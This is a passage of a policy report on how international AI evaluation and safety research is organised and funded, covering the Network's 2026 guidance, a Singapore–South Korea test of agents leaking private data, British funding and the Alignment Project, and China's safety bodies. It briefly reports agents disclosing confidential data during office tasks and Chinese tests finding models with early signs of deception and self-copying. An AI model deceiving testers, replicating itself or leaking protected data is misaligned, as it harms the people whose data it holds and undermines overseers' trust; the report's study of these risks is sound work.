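Many tests of agents involve an attacker, but Singapore and South Korea tested whether an agent would leak private data during ordinary office work, with nobody trying to trick it. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) devised 12 tasks for *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, including welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking a flight. In one, the agent has to schedule a meeting with another company and circulate notes from the previous meeting. The notes mention that the agent's own company is thinking of suing the other, so a safe agent sends that part only to people at its own company.

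Each institute built its own version of the software and ran every task ten times with each of three models, which comes to 720 runs. Baek and colleagues counted a run as a full success only if the agent did everything correctly and handled the data safely. The full success rate ranged from 16.7 to 58.3 per cent in Singapore's runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks, and from 15 to 35 per cent in South Korea's. The agents met 80 to 100 per cent of the individual safety criteria, but a single failure, such as a leaked password, can still cause harm.

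Models that completed a task correctly could still fail on safety. In another task, a customer chasing a delayed laptop presses the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which it must not reveal. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every criterion for correct work but broke at least one safety criterion in every run. An evaluator who checked only whether the customer got an answer would have given both full marks.

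The gap between the two institutes' results is as important as the leaks. On the six tasks that Singapore had designed, the best model fully succeeded in 58.3 per cent of runs on Singapore's software and 35 per cent on South Korea's, although the tasks and marking criteria were the same. If a regulator had set the pass mark at 50 per cent, the model would have passed in Singapore and failed in South Korea. Baek and colleagues do not name the models, so the results are mostly useful to other testers, and a company cannot use them directly to choose an agent.

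### The 2026 guidance and what it leaves out

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first common guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It covers automated tests, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers.

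Under the guidance, evaluators should first write down why they are running the test and exactly what ability it should measure. Then they choose an existing benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, and check whether it is hard enough to tell good models apart and whether the model may have seen the answers in training. They need to try different prompts and settings, because a badly prompted model can look less capable than it is. Finally, they run the test, keep records and look for faults. If a model marks the answers, people should mark a sample too.

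The guidance excludes much of the subject, including attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), and studies of whether a model makes a person better at a task than an internet search would. The last two matter a great deal for safety, because a propensity test might show that a model tends to deceive its users, and a study of human performance might show that it helps a novice make a weapon. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results, although in 2024 the members gave this as the example of what it would cover.

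There is a practical case for starting with automated tests, because new evaluators will probably run those first. The Network says it may cover the other kinds later, with particular attention to agents. But the guidance warns that automating can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. The Network's own agenda could shift in the same way, because ten governments can agree much more easily on how to mark a multiple-choice test than on what counts as deception.

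The guidance is voluntary, but it could matter indirectly in Europe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. An evaluator who has followed the Network's steps would find it easier to show that an evaluation meets this requirement.

Singapore, Canada and France each took up one of the open questions from San Diego. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) introduces the three papers together:

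- The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that people use finished products, so evaluators should test those as well as the models inside them. A model may invent a historical fact, but a customer service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy. The institute wants tests that use a product's real tools, filters and typical users, and it lists benchmarks for sectors such as health, law and finance as a gap for researchers to fill.
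- Canada's paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the federal industry department, recommends openness by default. Evaluators should publish their methods, margins of error and any ties to the developer. A score of 83 out of 100, for example, really means something between 74 and 89, so a rival's 87 may not be better. They should hold back details that would help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards, and enough test questions to stop developers from training on them.
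- France's institute wrote about what to do when time, money and expertise run short. It advises evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then to start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

The French advice is the most directly relevant to who sets the agenda, because if every test has to serve a decision, the people making that decision choose what to test.

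### How the mandates differ

The table compares nine public bodies outside Britain, China and the United States. Eight represent members of the Network, and the ninth is India's institute. Official mandates tend to mention every risk, so the last column also reflects what each body has worked on.

| Body | Answers to | Does its own research? | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | The Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Some, mainly on how to design tests | Test methods and standards |
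| South Korea | ETRI, a state research institute, where it opened in 2024 | Yes | Synthetic content and data leaks by agents |
| Singapore | IMDA, the digital agency | Yes | Leaks, fraud and failures in everyday products; safety across languages |
| Canada | The federal industry department | Yes, partly through the National Research Council and academics | Sound testing and reporting; no single risk stands out |
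| France | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Yes, through existing bodies such as Inria and the national testing laboratory | Risks to national security; reliability of models |
| Australia | The Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Yes, with outside researchers | Test methods, including safety across languages and hacking by agents |
| Kenya | The government; it had no dedicated institute when it joined | Contributes to joint tests | Fraud, and safety in Kiswahili |
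| EU AI Office | The European Commission's digital department | Yes, alongside regulation | "Systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models |
| India (outside the Network) | The electronics and IT ministry, through the IndiaAI Mission | Mostly through universities and other partners | Bias, deepfakes and risks specific to Indian society |

The EU AI Office enforces the AI Act and so has legal powers over companies, while the other institutes depend much more on goodwill. In *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, doubted that the office could also do an institute's research. It noted that more than 100 days after its launch the office had not hired a head for its AI safety unit or a chief scientist, and that companies might be wary of cooperating with a body that could also punish them. The think tank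 suggested leaving the research to a new institution. The office has since run hacking tests with Britain and Australia, so enforcement and research are at least compatible.

The parent body is a fair guide to the other institutes' priorities. Singapore's IMDA wants businesses to use AI with confidence, and its institute studies the chatbots and office assistants that businesses buy. France put its institute under security officials and assigned it to analyse national security risks. None of the nine institutes makes employment its top priority or reports to a labour ministry.

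Size matters too, because a small institute has to borrow researchers, whose interests are then likely to influence what gets tested. For the language test, Australia drew on its national science agency, a university and three private or non-profit groups, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Members without a large institute can still contribute. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on phishing, impersonation and similar frauds for the test of agents, about one in eight of all the fraud tasks. It is still the Network's only African member, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an institute for the whole continent, partly so that African priorities are heard abroad.

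### Did the Network retreat from safety?

Critics see the Network's new name as part of an American campaign against the word "safety". In February 2025, Axios (2025) reported that no staff at the American institute had been invited to the Paris summit, at a time when the Trump administration was targeting them for dismissal. A month later, NIST told its partner scientists to stop listing "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. In June the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Network changed its name in December, and The National (2026) reported that NIST removed "safety" from the name of its AI consortium in May 2026.

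*Position* (2026), a paper on whether tests of behaviour can verify safety claims, describes the Network's members as part of a wider shift away from checking for catastrophic risks before a model's release. It accepts that each change of name or summit theme had its own cause, but finds that they all moved in this direction. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) goes further, arguing that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing and that the Network's coordinating role is "increasingly nominal".

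The record supports the point about testing. The United States helped lead the pilot in 2024 but is not listed as a participant in either later exercise. The change of government may not fully explain this absence, because the language test was finished by 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, and translating its 6,000 prompts had presumably started before the inauguration. American involvement did not end entirely, since the hacking tests used software that CAISI had written.

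The United States has more than a nominal role in the Network's other work. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the 2026 guidance builds on a draft that NIST had already written. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST said that CAISI takes part in order to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the members' preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. This is good evidence that the United States influenced the content, but it does not show that Washington demanded the new name. Britain, the new coordinator, had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name ten months before the Network changed its name.

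Defenders of the new name say it describes the work better. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, from a project for civil society groups, presents the change as a long-term commitment to rigorous tests that countries can compare. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* (2025), from a company that audits AI systems, calls the older term "sometimes ambiguous". Another argument is diplomatic. A European regulator, a Kenyan ministry and the Trump administration have few other projects in common, but governments that disagree about which risks matter can still agree that a test should be repeatable.

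The diplomatic argument is the best one, because the United States stayed and the members produced guidance that all ten could accept. To reach that agreement, they narrowed its scope. Britain's institute and others still study dangerous behaviour on their own or in pairs, as Singapore and South Korea did, but the shared method so far covers only what a model can do. Guidance on agents is due next. If the members can also agree on how to test whether a model deceives people or helps them build weapons, the critics will have much less to object to.

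## Who pays for AI safety research outside the United States?

Governments, AI companies and charitable foundations pay for AI safety research outside the United States, often through shared funds. Whoever writes a shared fund's list of research problems can direct the other funders' money as well as their own. Britain is the best-documented case. Its AI Security Institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models, as Reid reported in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026).

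### What Britain spends

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs the AI Security Institute. In October 2025, it planned to give the institute £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, which would be enough to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025).

A year later the government changed course. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, it announced an extra £120 million for the institute and £165 million for protection against biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for either sum, although it specifies three years for the £23 million going to the AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effects on the economy. Spread over two years, the £120 million would double the first institute's planned budget, but over the three financial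 years that remain in the department's plan after the current one, it would raise that budget by two thirds.

The table lists the main sums. They cover different periods and different kinds of support, so they should not be added together.

| Money | Amount | Period announced |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, budget planned in 2025 | £60 million a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| AI Security Institute, extra | £120 million | None |
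| AI Biosecurity Lab, government money | £100 million | None |
| AI Biosecurity Lab, credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million | None |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | None |
| Centre for finding weak points in British computer systems | £70 million | None |
| National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents for cyber defence | £60 million | First phase, no dates |

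Recent scares help explain the increase. According to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, concern had grown after security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

The technology industry also wanted the increase. Its British trade association, techUK, had asked for more money for the institute before the Budget, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026). The institute has little power to punish anyone and its tests can reassure customers, which may help explain the industry's support.

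Much of the new money will not pay for AI safety research in the usual sense. The AI Biosecurity Lab will start by using AI to spot outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to the government text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. That could protect people from a pathogen designed with a chatbot's help, but it would be just as useful against a natural one, and it is separate from testing whether a chatbot would give such help. The cyber money is mainly for defending computer systems. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports a smaller item that is closer to safety, £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

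Britain spends far more on AI research in general than on the AI Security Institute. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030, according to the government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The institute's planned budget for those four years was £240 million before the £120 million increase. Anthropic, one of the companies the institute tests, had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in a single year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Even if the institute spent the whole increase in one year, that would be a little over 1 per cent of Anthropic's figure.

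### How the Alignment Project chooses what to fund

The institute has stretched its budget by persuading others to pay into a fund it runs, the Alignment Project. The project opened in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and foundations, and had £27 million by February 2026. The institute's earlier Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, was a conventional scheme that offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000. It had £5 million, Turner reported for the technology news site DIGIT.

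The AI Security Institute wrote the Project's list of research problems, which starts from two questions: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it tries to, and how to build systems that do not try. The institute's *Our priority research areas* then breaks these questions down by academic discipline, so that a mathematician or an economist can go straight to the relevant part.

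The AI Security Institute's list of research problems covers some disciplines in much more detail than others. The institute says this mostly reflects what its staff and their collaborators have worked on so far, and that applicants should not take it as a ranking. It probably works as one anyway, because applicants in well-covered fields have open problems and earlier work to build on, while those in thinly covered fields have to explain why their problem belongs. The institute accepts ideas from outside the list, but its guide, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, "particularly" welcomes ideas that match it.

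Applicants first sent an outline, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and by when, and 200 on the budget. They also had to choose the listed area that best fitted their idea. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101 applications.

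Shortlisted applicants then spent about four weeks writing a full proposal with their research sponsor. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and 60 projects won funding. Only one in eight applicants reached the shortlist, but about 60 per cent of those who did won a grant. The first round eliminated about 700 ideas based on a few pages each, with only a week between the deadline and the results. Reviewers could have started on early outlines before the deadline, but many researchers submit at the last minute.

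Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged £450,000 (£27 million divided by 60), though the packages could include computing credits as well as cash. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after a project has reported on its milestones. This delay may make it hard for a new non-profit to pay salaries, though a large university can easily wait.

The winners came from only eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund was open to the whole world but supported researchers in fewer than a fifth of the countries that applications came from. This does not prove bias, because a few countries may have sent most of the strong applications.

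The institute picked out three projects to show the range:

- LawZero, a Canadian non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone.
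- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. One of their subjects is memory. A developer can make an AI system forget something on purpose, which an employer cannot do with a person, and this may offer new ways to control its behaviour.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will settle on. Theirs should follow a known probability distribution, and they want to find out whether that would let developers steer training towards safer models.

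All three are outside Britain, and two are at American universities. DSIT named seven members of the Project's advisory board, five of whom work at American universities or non-profits. The other two are Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Bengio.

Some advisers also have links to the fund's donors or grant recipients. Bengio advises a project that gave his own non-profit a grant. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University joined the board of OpenAI, one of the biggest donors, in 2024. As far as the published rules show, the advisory board is separate from the panel that scores proposals, so neither link is evidence of favouritism. But the guidance for applicants has no rule on advisers' conflicts of interest. If the institute has an internal rule, it could easily publish it.

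In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute said that applications for the Project's second round would open that summer. By August it had changed the Project's website to say that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Researchers who had spent the spring preparing a proposal had nowhere to send it, at least for the time being. Such uncertain funding makes long projects hard to plan, and a university is unlikely to create a permanent post in alignment based on a single round of grants.

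### Other governments' money

Canada and Australia contribute money to the Alignment Project instead of running a rival to it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute offered up to $1 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, specifically for Canadian research, through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). Australia's institute joined later, and the British announcements do not include the amount it contributed.

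This arrangement suits a small funder like Canada, which gets outside reviewers and a large pool of applicants without setting up its own competition. Canadian officials can keep the money in Canada, but in return for these benefits they largely accept Britain's list of problems, which reflects the London institute's definition of alignment research.

Neither the European Union nor any Asian government funds the Project. South Korea has instead pledged public money to the Network's international research agenda on AI-generated content. Singapore has paid for joint tests and for the meetings that produced the Singapore Consensus, which gives it influence over research priorities without a large grant fund.

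The EU pays for research mainly through Horizon Europe, a general programme in which AI safety competes with subjects such as cancer and batteries. For much of the money, the European Commission drafts calls for proposals on particular subjects, and representatives of the member states vote on them. The European Research Council, also part of the programme, lets scientists propose their own subjects and judges the proposals on quality. A researcher with an unusual idea about alignment would probably have a better chance there, while one whose work helps to enforce the AI Act could look for a suitable call.

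Britain helps pay for Horizon Europe, although it has left the EU and can only observe when member states vote. DSIT expected to spend about £2.1 billion on EU programmes in 2026/27, including Horizon Europe and the Copernicus satellites. That is 35 times the AI Security Institute's planned budget for the same year, though only a small part of the £2.1 billion is likely to go to AI safety. The EU's next programme is due to start in 2028, and member states were still negotiating its size and scope when DSIT made its plans.

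Britain also has the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up to back risky projects that ordinary funders might turn down. Each ARIA programme director chooses a problem and builds a programme around it, so one person's judgement matters more than it would if a committee decided. In 2024 ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. The government plans to increase ARIA's budget from £220 million in 2026/27 to £400 million in 2029/30. That budget covers all of ARIA's fields, and DSIT's plan does not specify a share for AI safety.

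These funders have different weaknesses. A specialist institute knows the field well but may favour the problems its own staff work on. The EU's committees bring in more points of view, but they are slow, and AI models can change a lot between the drafting of a call for proposals and the first results. ARIA can move faster, but it risks committing much of its funding to one director's theory.

### Foundations that fund across borders

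Private foundations can give money in any country without a minister's approval. Several back the Alignment Project, including the American philanthropies Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy. Another American funder, the Omidyar Network, helps pay for the UN's AI panel.

Some of the Project's private backers may want a return on their money. The Project offers successful applicants venture capital as well as grants, to speed up alignment research that could become a business. This could bring in money that would never be donated. It could also favour work that someone can sell, such as a tool for monitoring AI agents, over a mathematical result that anyone can use for free.

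A foundation can also base a whole programme on a contested forecast. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals from Astralis Foundation and the funder Macroscopic Ventures, starts from the forecast that AI able to automate AI research will probably exist within a decade, almost certainly first in the United States or China. The funders think progress could then speed up enormously, with risks that include human extinction, and they want to know what other countries can do about it.

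They expect to give out around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Julian Hazell and Oscar Delaney drafted the call, with six advisers, one of whom was Bengio. It has five headings:

- helping middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the United States and China, to recognise what is at stake;
- building up their leverage, for example through their part in making computer chips;
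- using that leverage to make AI safer;
- helping the United States and China to coordinate;
- bringing more people into the field.

The first form took less than an hour for applicants who already had an idea. The deadline was 23 October 2026, and the funders aimed to decide within eight weeks, so the last applicants should hear by about 18 December.

The Astralis call covers policy, which the Singapore Consensus leaves out. The call could fund a study of how a country with an important chip supplier should use its position. Such a study would not fit the Alignment Project.

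The Astralis Foundation's examples of the countries it has in mind are all rich: Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, as well as blocs such as the EU. The foundation says the list is not fixed and that it will consider good proposals about others, so a researcher in Brazil or India could apply. But that researcher would first have to argue that their country matters, unlike one in the Netherlands.

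Nobody outside a foundation can vote down its priorities, whereas taxpayers can at least complain to a minister about the AI Security Institute, and a parliamentary committee can question its staff. But a foundation can pay for awkward research that a government would avoid, including research on the government's own mistakes. The Astralis call is unusually open about its reasoning. It names its drafters and advisers and cites the forecasts it relies on, so sceptics can see which assumptions to challenge.

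### Should companies pay for research on their own products?

Four of the sixteen backers named by the Alignment Project sell AI models or the computing power to run them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Critics of such arrangements worry that a company will pay only for research that cannot embarrass it, or that researchers hoping for another grant will censor themselves.

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund. It announced the grant on 19 February 2026, as Business Today reported. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money "does not create a new program or selection process" and does not influence the existing one, but lets the fund support more projects that reviewers have already approved.

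This is believable for the first round, because OpenAI joined after experts had reviewed the outlines and full proposals, so it had little opportunity to shape them. There is also a good argument for taking the money. AI companies create the risks and can afford to pay for studying them, and a common fund puts a public body between the company and the researcher. Direct grants from OpenAI to professors of its choice would be more worrying.

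But the statement covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the Project from the start, before anyone had applied. The rules for applicants allow each funder to "review and score" proposals by its own criteria before the final decisions. They also let funders remove an applicant who fails their background checks, and for-profit applicants face extra terms that depend on the funders' requirements. None of this shows that a company blocked a project. The AI Security Institute could clarify the funders' influence by publishing which of them scored proposals and whether their scores changed any result.

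OpenAI's view of how research should be divided matters more than its effect on which projects are selected. The company says that firms like itself are uniquely placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders often find such research difficult. It sees independent researchers as especially valuable for theoretical and exploratory ideas. For the fund, it mentions subjects including game theory, cryptography and cognitive science.

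Outsiders probably do have an advantage in pure theory, and OpenAI cannot give its unreleased models to everyone who asks. As a result, the companies do most of the research on how their own best models behave. A mathematician with a grant can prove something about how a future system might be controlled. But a researcher needs access to OpenAI's latest model to find out whether it deceives its testers, and OpenAI can refuse that access, so this work is difficult for outsiders partly because of the company's own decisions.

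Credits have similar limits. Researchers can spend them only on using the issuing company's models, and they don't entitle researchers to see a model's internal workings or the data it was trained on. Giving £100 million in credits also probably costs a company less than giving £100 million in cash.

The AI Biosecurity Lab will be a large test of this kind of support. OpenAI has promised it £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits along with technical help. Both will also give it special access to models. The credits could be worth twice the government's contribution, so the lab's scientists will have a strong incentive to design their work around the two companies' products. That is a minor problem for developing a vaccine, but it would be more serious if the lab wanted to publish evidence that one of the companies' models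 made biological attacks easier.

The lab will be an independent non-profit. The government also wants charitable donors to support it, which could make it less dependent on the two companies. Google DeepMind plans to work with the lab too. A lab with several suppliers can switch more easily, but only if it has not built its tools around one company's model.

The AI Security Institute is in a stronger position because taxpayers pay for most of its work. If OpenAI withdrew its £5.6 million, the institute would still have a planned budget of £60 million a year. It depends on the companies much more for early access to their models than for money. It recently agreed a new research partnership with Google DeepMind. The extra £120 million will pay for more testers and computers, but it does not oblige any company to hand over a model.

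People also move between the government and the companies. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the new lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to Reid. The AI Security Institute advertises that its staff include senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A good testing team would be hard to build without hiring from the companies that make the models, but people who have worked in the same few places are likely to agree about which problems are interesting, whatever the rules for selecting grants.

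Researchers can avoid some of this dependence by studying open-weight models, which they can use without asking the developer, but these models lag behind the best closed ones. When the AI Security Institute compared models on cyber tasks, it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A university can therefore use open models to learn a good deal about what the leading American models could do half a year ago, but it will be relying instead on Chinese developers, who made both of those models.

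## How are priorities set in China?

The Chinese Communist Party sets the broad direction of AI research in China. Ministries, a standards committee and state-backed laboratories turn that direction into grants, tests and rules, with much help from companies. Some of these bodies study the same dangers as the British institute. But China is outside the Network, so its scientists meet foreign colleagues elsewhere, for example while drafting the Singapore Consensus.

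Chinese priorities are hard to interpret partly because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may want to keep models under human control, protect power stations from hackers or stop chatbots from criticising the Communist Party.

### From party plans to research

In July 2024 the party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets domestic policy roughly once every five years. The committee called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI, and grouped AI safety with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*. Official translators used the English word "safety", although they had used "security" in some earlier documents.

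The Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, held a study session on AI in April 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, the session's main themes were industrial uses, self-reliance and AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable". These themes are broad enough that a laboratory can cite the session in a grant application either to study deceptive models or to put AI into steel mills.

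Government bodies settle the details. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs the large national research programmes. The National Natural Science Foundation of China funds basic research and steers it partly through guides that list the topics it wants. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, promotes AI in industry. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates public chatbots, so it largely decides what companies must test before launching one.

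Companies have some influence over these rules. Alibaba and Huawei are among the contributors to the country's main framework on AI safety, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. Firms also belong to the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which institutions led by the NDRC founded in 2017 and which has since issued voluntary safety commitments. Such alliances also give the state influence over companies. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a study by CSET at Georgetown University, describes how they help officials bring party committees into the management of private firms.

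### The main safety bodies

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) represents China in dealings with foreign safety institutes. It officially launched in February 2025, during the Paris summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents it as China's attempt to gain a place in international discussions of AI safety. The association's Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order.

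CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions and relies on their laboratories. The founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). In July 2026 the association brought more than 70 people to a workshop in Shanghai on testing and standards, including visitors from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who sits on the Singapore Consensus steering committee, told them that the three main risks of frontier AI were misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion".

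The Shanghai AI Laboratory's work is the most similar to the British institute's. In 2025 its researchers assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models, including DeepSeek, Claude and GPT. Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us* reports that the models could already give some help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and showed early signs of deception and of being able to copy themselves. Models built to reason step by step were generally more capable and less safe. The laboratory also helps shape official standards, because one of its staff chairs the standards committee's working group on AI safety.

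CAICT, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tests products closer to the market. All 15 models its researchers tested made things up more than 10 per cent of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT invited companies to register for another round in 2026. It kept most of the earlier results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Anonymity probably makes firms more willing to take part, but customers cannot use the results to avoid the worst model.

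The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) does technical work and proposes international rules. Its best-known researcher is Zeng Yi, who also works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

This work can change direction quickly when a new product catches on. After OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, became popular in China, Beijing-AISI released a tool for auditing its security. CAICT and two universities disclosed a flaw in OpenClaw and provided a patch, while Tsinghua and the payments company Ant Group published a framework for securing it at each stage of use, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported. The standards committee then published a 90-page report on agents that lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Someone will have to work out how to test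 for the threat each standard addresses, so the list works as a research agenda even without a grant.

### What the safety framework covers

The same standards committee, known as TC260, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, the closest thing China has to an official list of AI risks. Version 1.0 appeared in September 2024. TC260 wrote version 2.0 with the national computer emergency response centre. It adopted that version on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*. Version 3.0 had replaced it by late September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

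Version 2.0 sorts risks into three groups. The first is faults in the technology, such as poisoned training data or a model whose decisions nobody can explain. The second is harm from using it, including fraud, cyberattacks and help with making weapons. The third is wider effects on society, from lost jobs to people losing control of AI.

The framework does not rank these risks by importance. Its drafters began work on a way to grade them, according to an official account in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. They suggest considering a system's purpose, its capability and how widely people use it. A chatbot in one shop would therefore get a low grade, while a similar model that helped run the electricity grid would get a much higher one. This is a sensible way for a regulator to decide which systems to inspect first, but it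 is less useful to a funder deciding whether a million yuan would do more good spent on deepfakes or on loss of control.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) called for studies of how AI systems reach decisions, how far people can trust them and how to correct their errors. Version 2.0 rewrote the safety guidelines to give technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes. It also added principles for trustworthy AI that are meant to keep it under human control. The framework has no budget and companies do not have to follow it, but TC260 also writes national standards and may include ideas from the framework in them.

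### How much research, and how much money?

The most useful count of Chinese safety research is now two and a half years old. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) reported nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. Eleven research groups wrote a large share of them. The topics included misuse of AI in biology and chemistry, tests of whether models seek power, and "unlearning" (removing knowledge from a trained model).

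Concordia AI decided which papers counted as frontier safety, and a stricter or looser definition would change the total. The total is also hard to compare with British or American output unless someone counts those papers the same way. It does show that Chinese researchers were working on the most speculative dangers before CnAISDA existed, so the association did not start that work.

There is less information about funding. The government has funded safety and alignment research for some time, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #7* reported, but there seems to be no public total to compare with the £60 million a year that Britain planned for its institute. Chinese safety grants are spread across national programmes, the science foundation, cities and universities, and a project on "trustworthy" AI might be about anything from face recognition to superintelligence. Any claim that China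 spends more or less than Britain on AI safety is therefore a guess.

### Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's global framework

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the World Internet Conference, is the most detailed recent Chinese-backed proposal on international AI safety. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The contributors include experts from Brazil, Britain, Germany, Russia and Sri Lanka alongside Tencent, China Mobile and state media, but all 14 people in the writing group come from Chinese institutions or the conference itself. Lingua Sinica, a newsletter on Chinese media, describes the conference as the annual forum of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The text was finished in November 2025 and came out as a preprint a year later.

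The paper calls safety the most important aim of global governance. It proposes that countries test frontier models together, share warnings and agree on emergency powers to suspend dangerous research or stop a model's deployment. An international body able to halt a company's research would have far more power than any institute in the Network has today.

They also make a case for development, arguing that safety rules will be neither fair nor effective if a few rich countries write them and the rest only comply. They cite a UN report on seven major AI governance initiatives, which found that only seven of the 193 member states took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none. Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Relative to income per head, a graphics processor can cost an African buyer 10 to 30 times as much as a buyer in a rich country.

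Their proposed remedies for this are mostly financial: development funds for AI, bonds, technology transfer and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets. Developers of the leading models would be mainly responsible for assessing them, and countries with less technology would have lighter duties. For researchers in poorer countries, building the computing centres and training the people needed to test a model would also count as safety work.

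The proposal would put the United Nations at the centre. The General Assembly would give a mandate to a new platform that could coordinate existing agencies, set standards and oversee how countries apply them. Binding conventions might follow later. The UN's scientific panel would sort risks by severity, so that experts could deal with routine ones and national leaders with the gravest. The models for the proposal include the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

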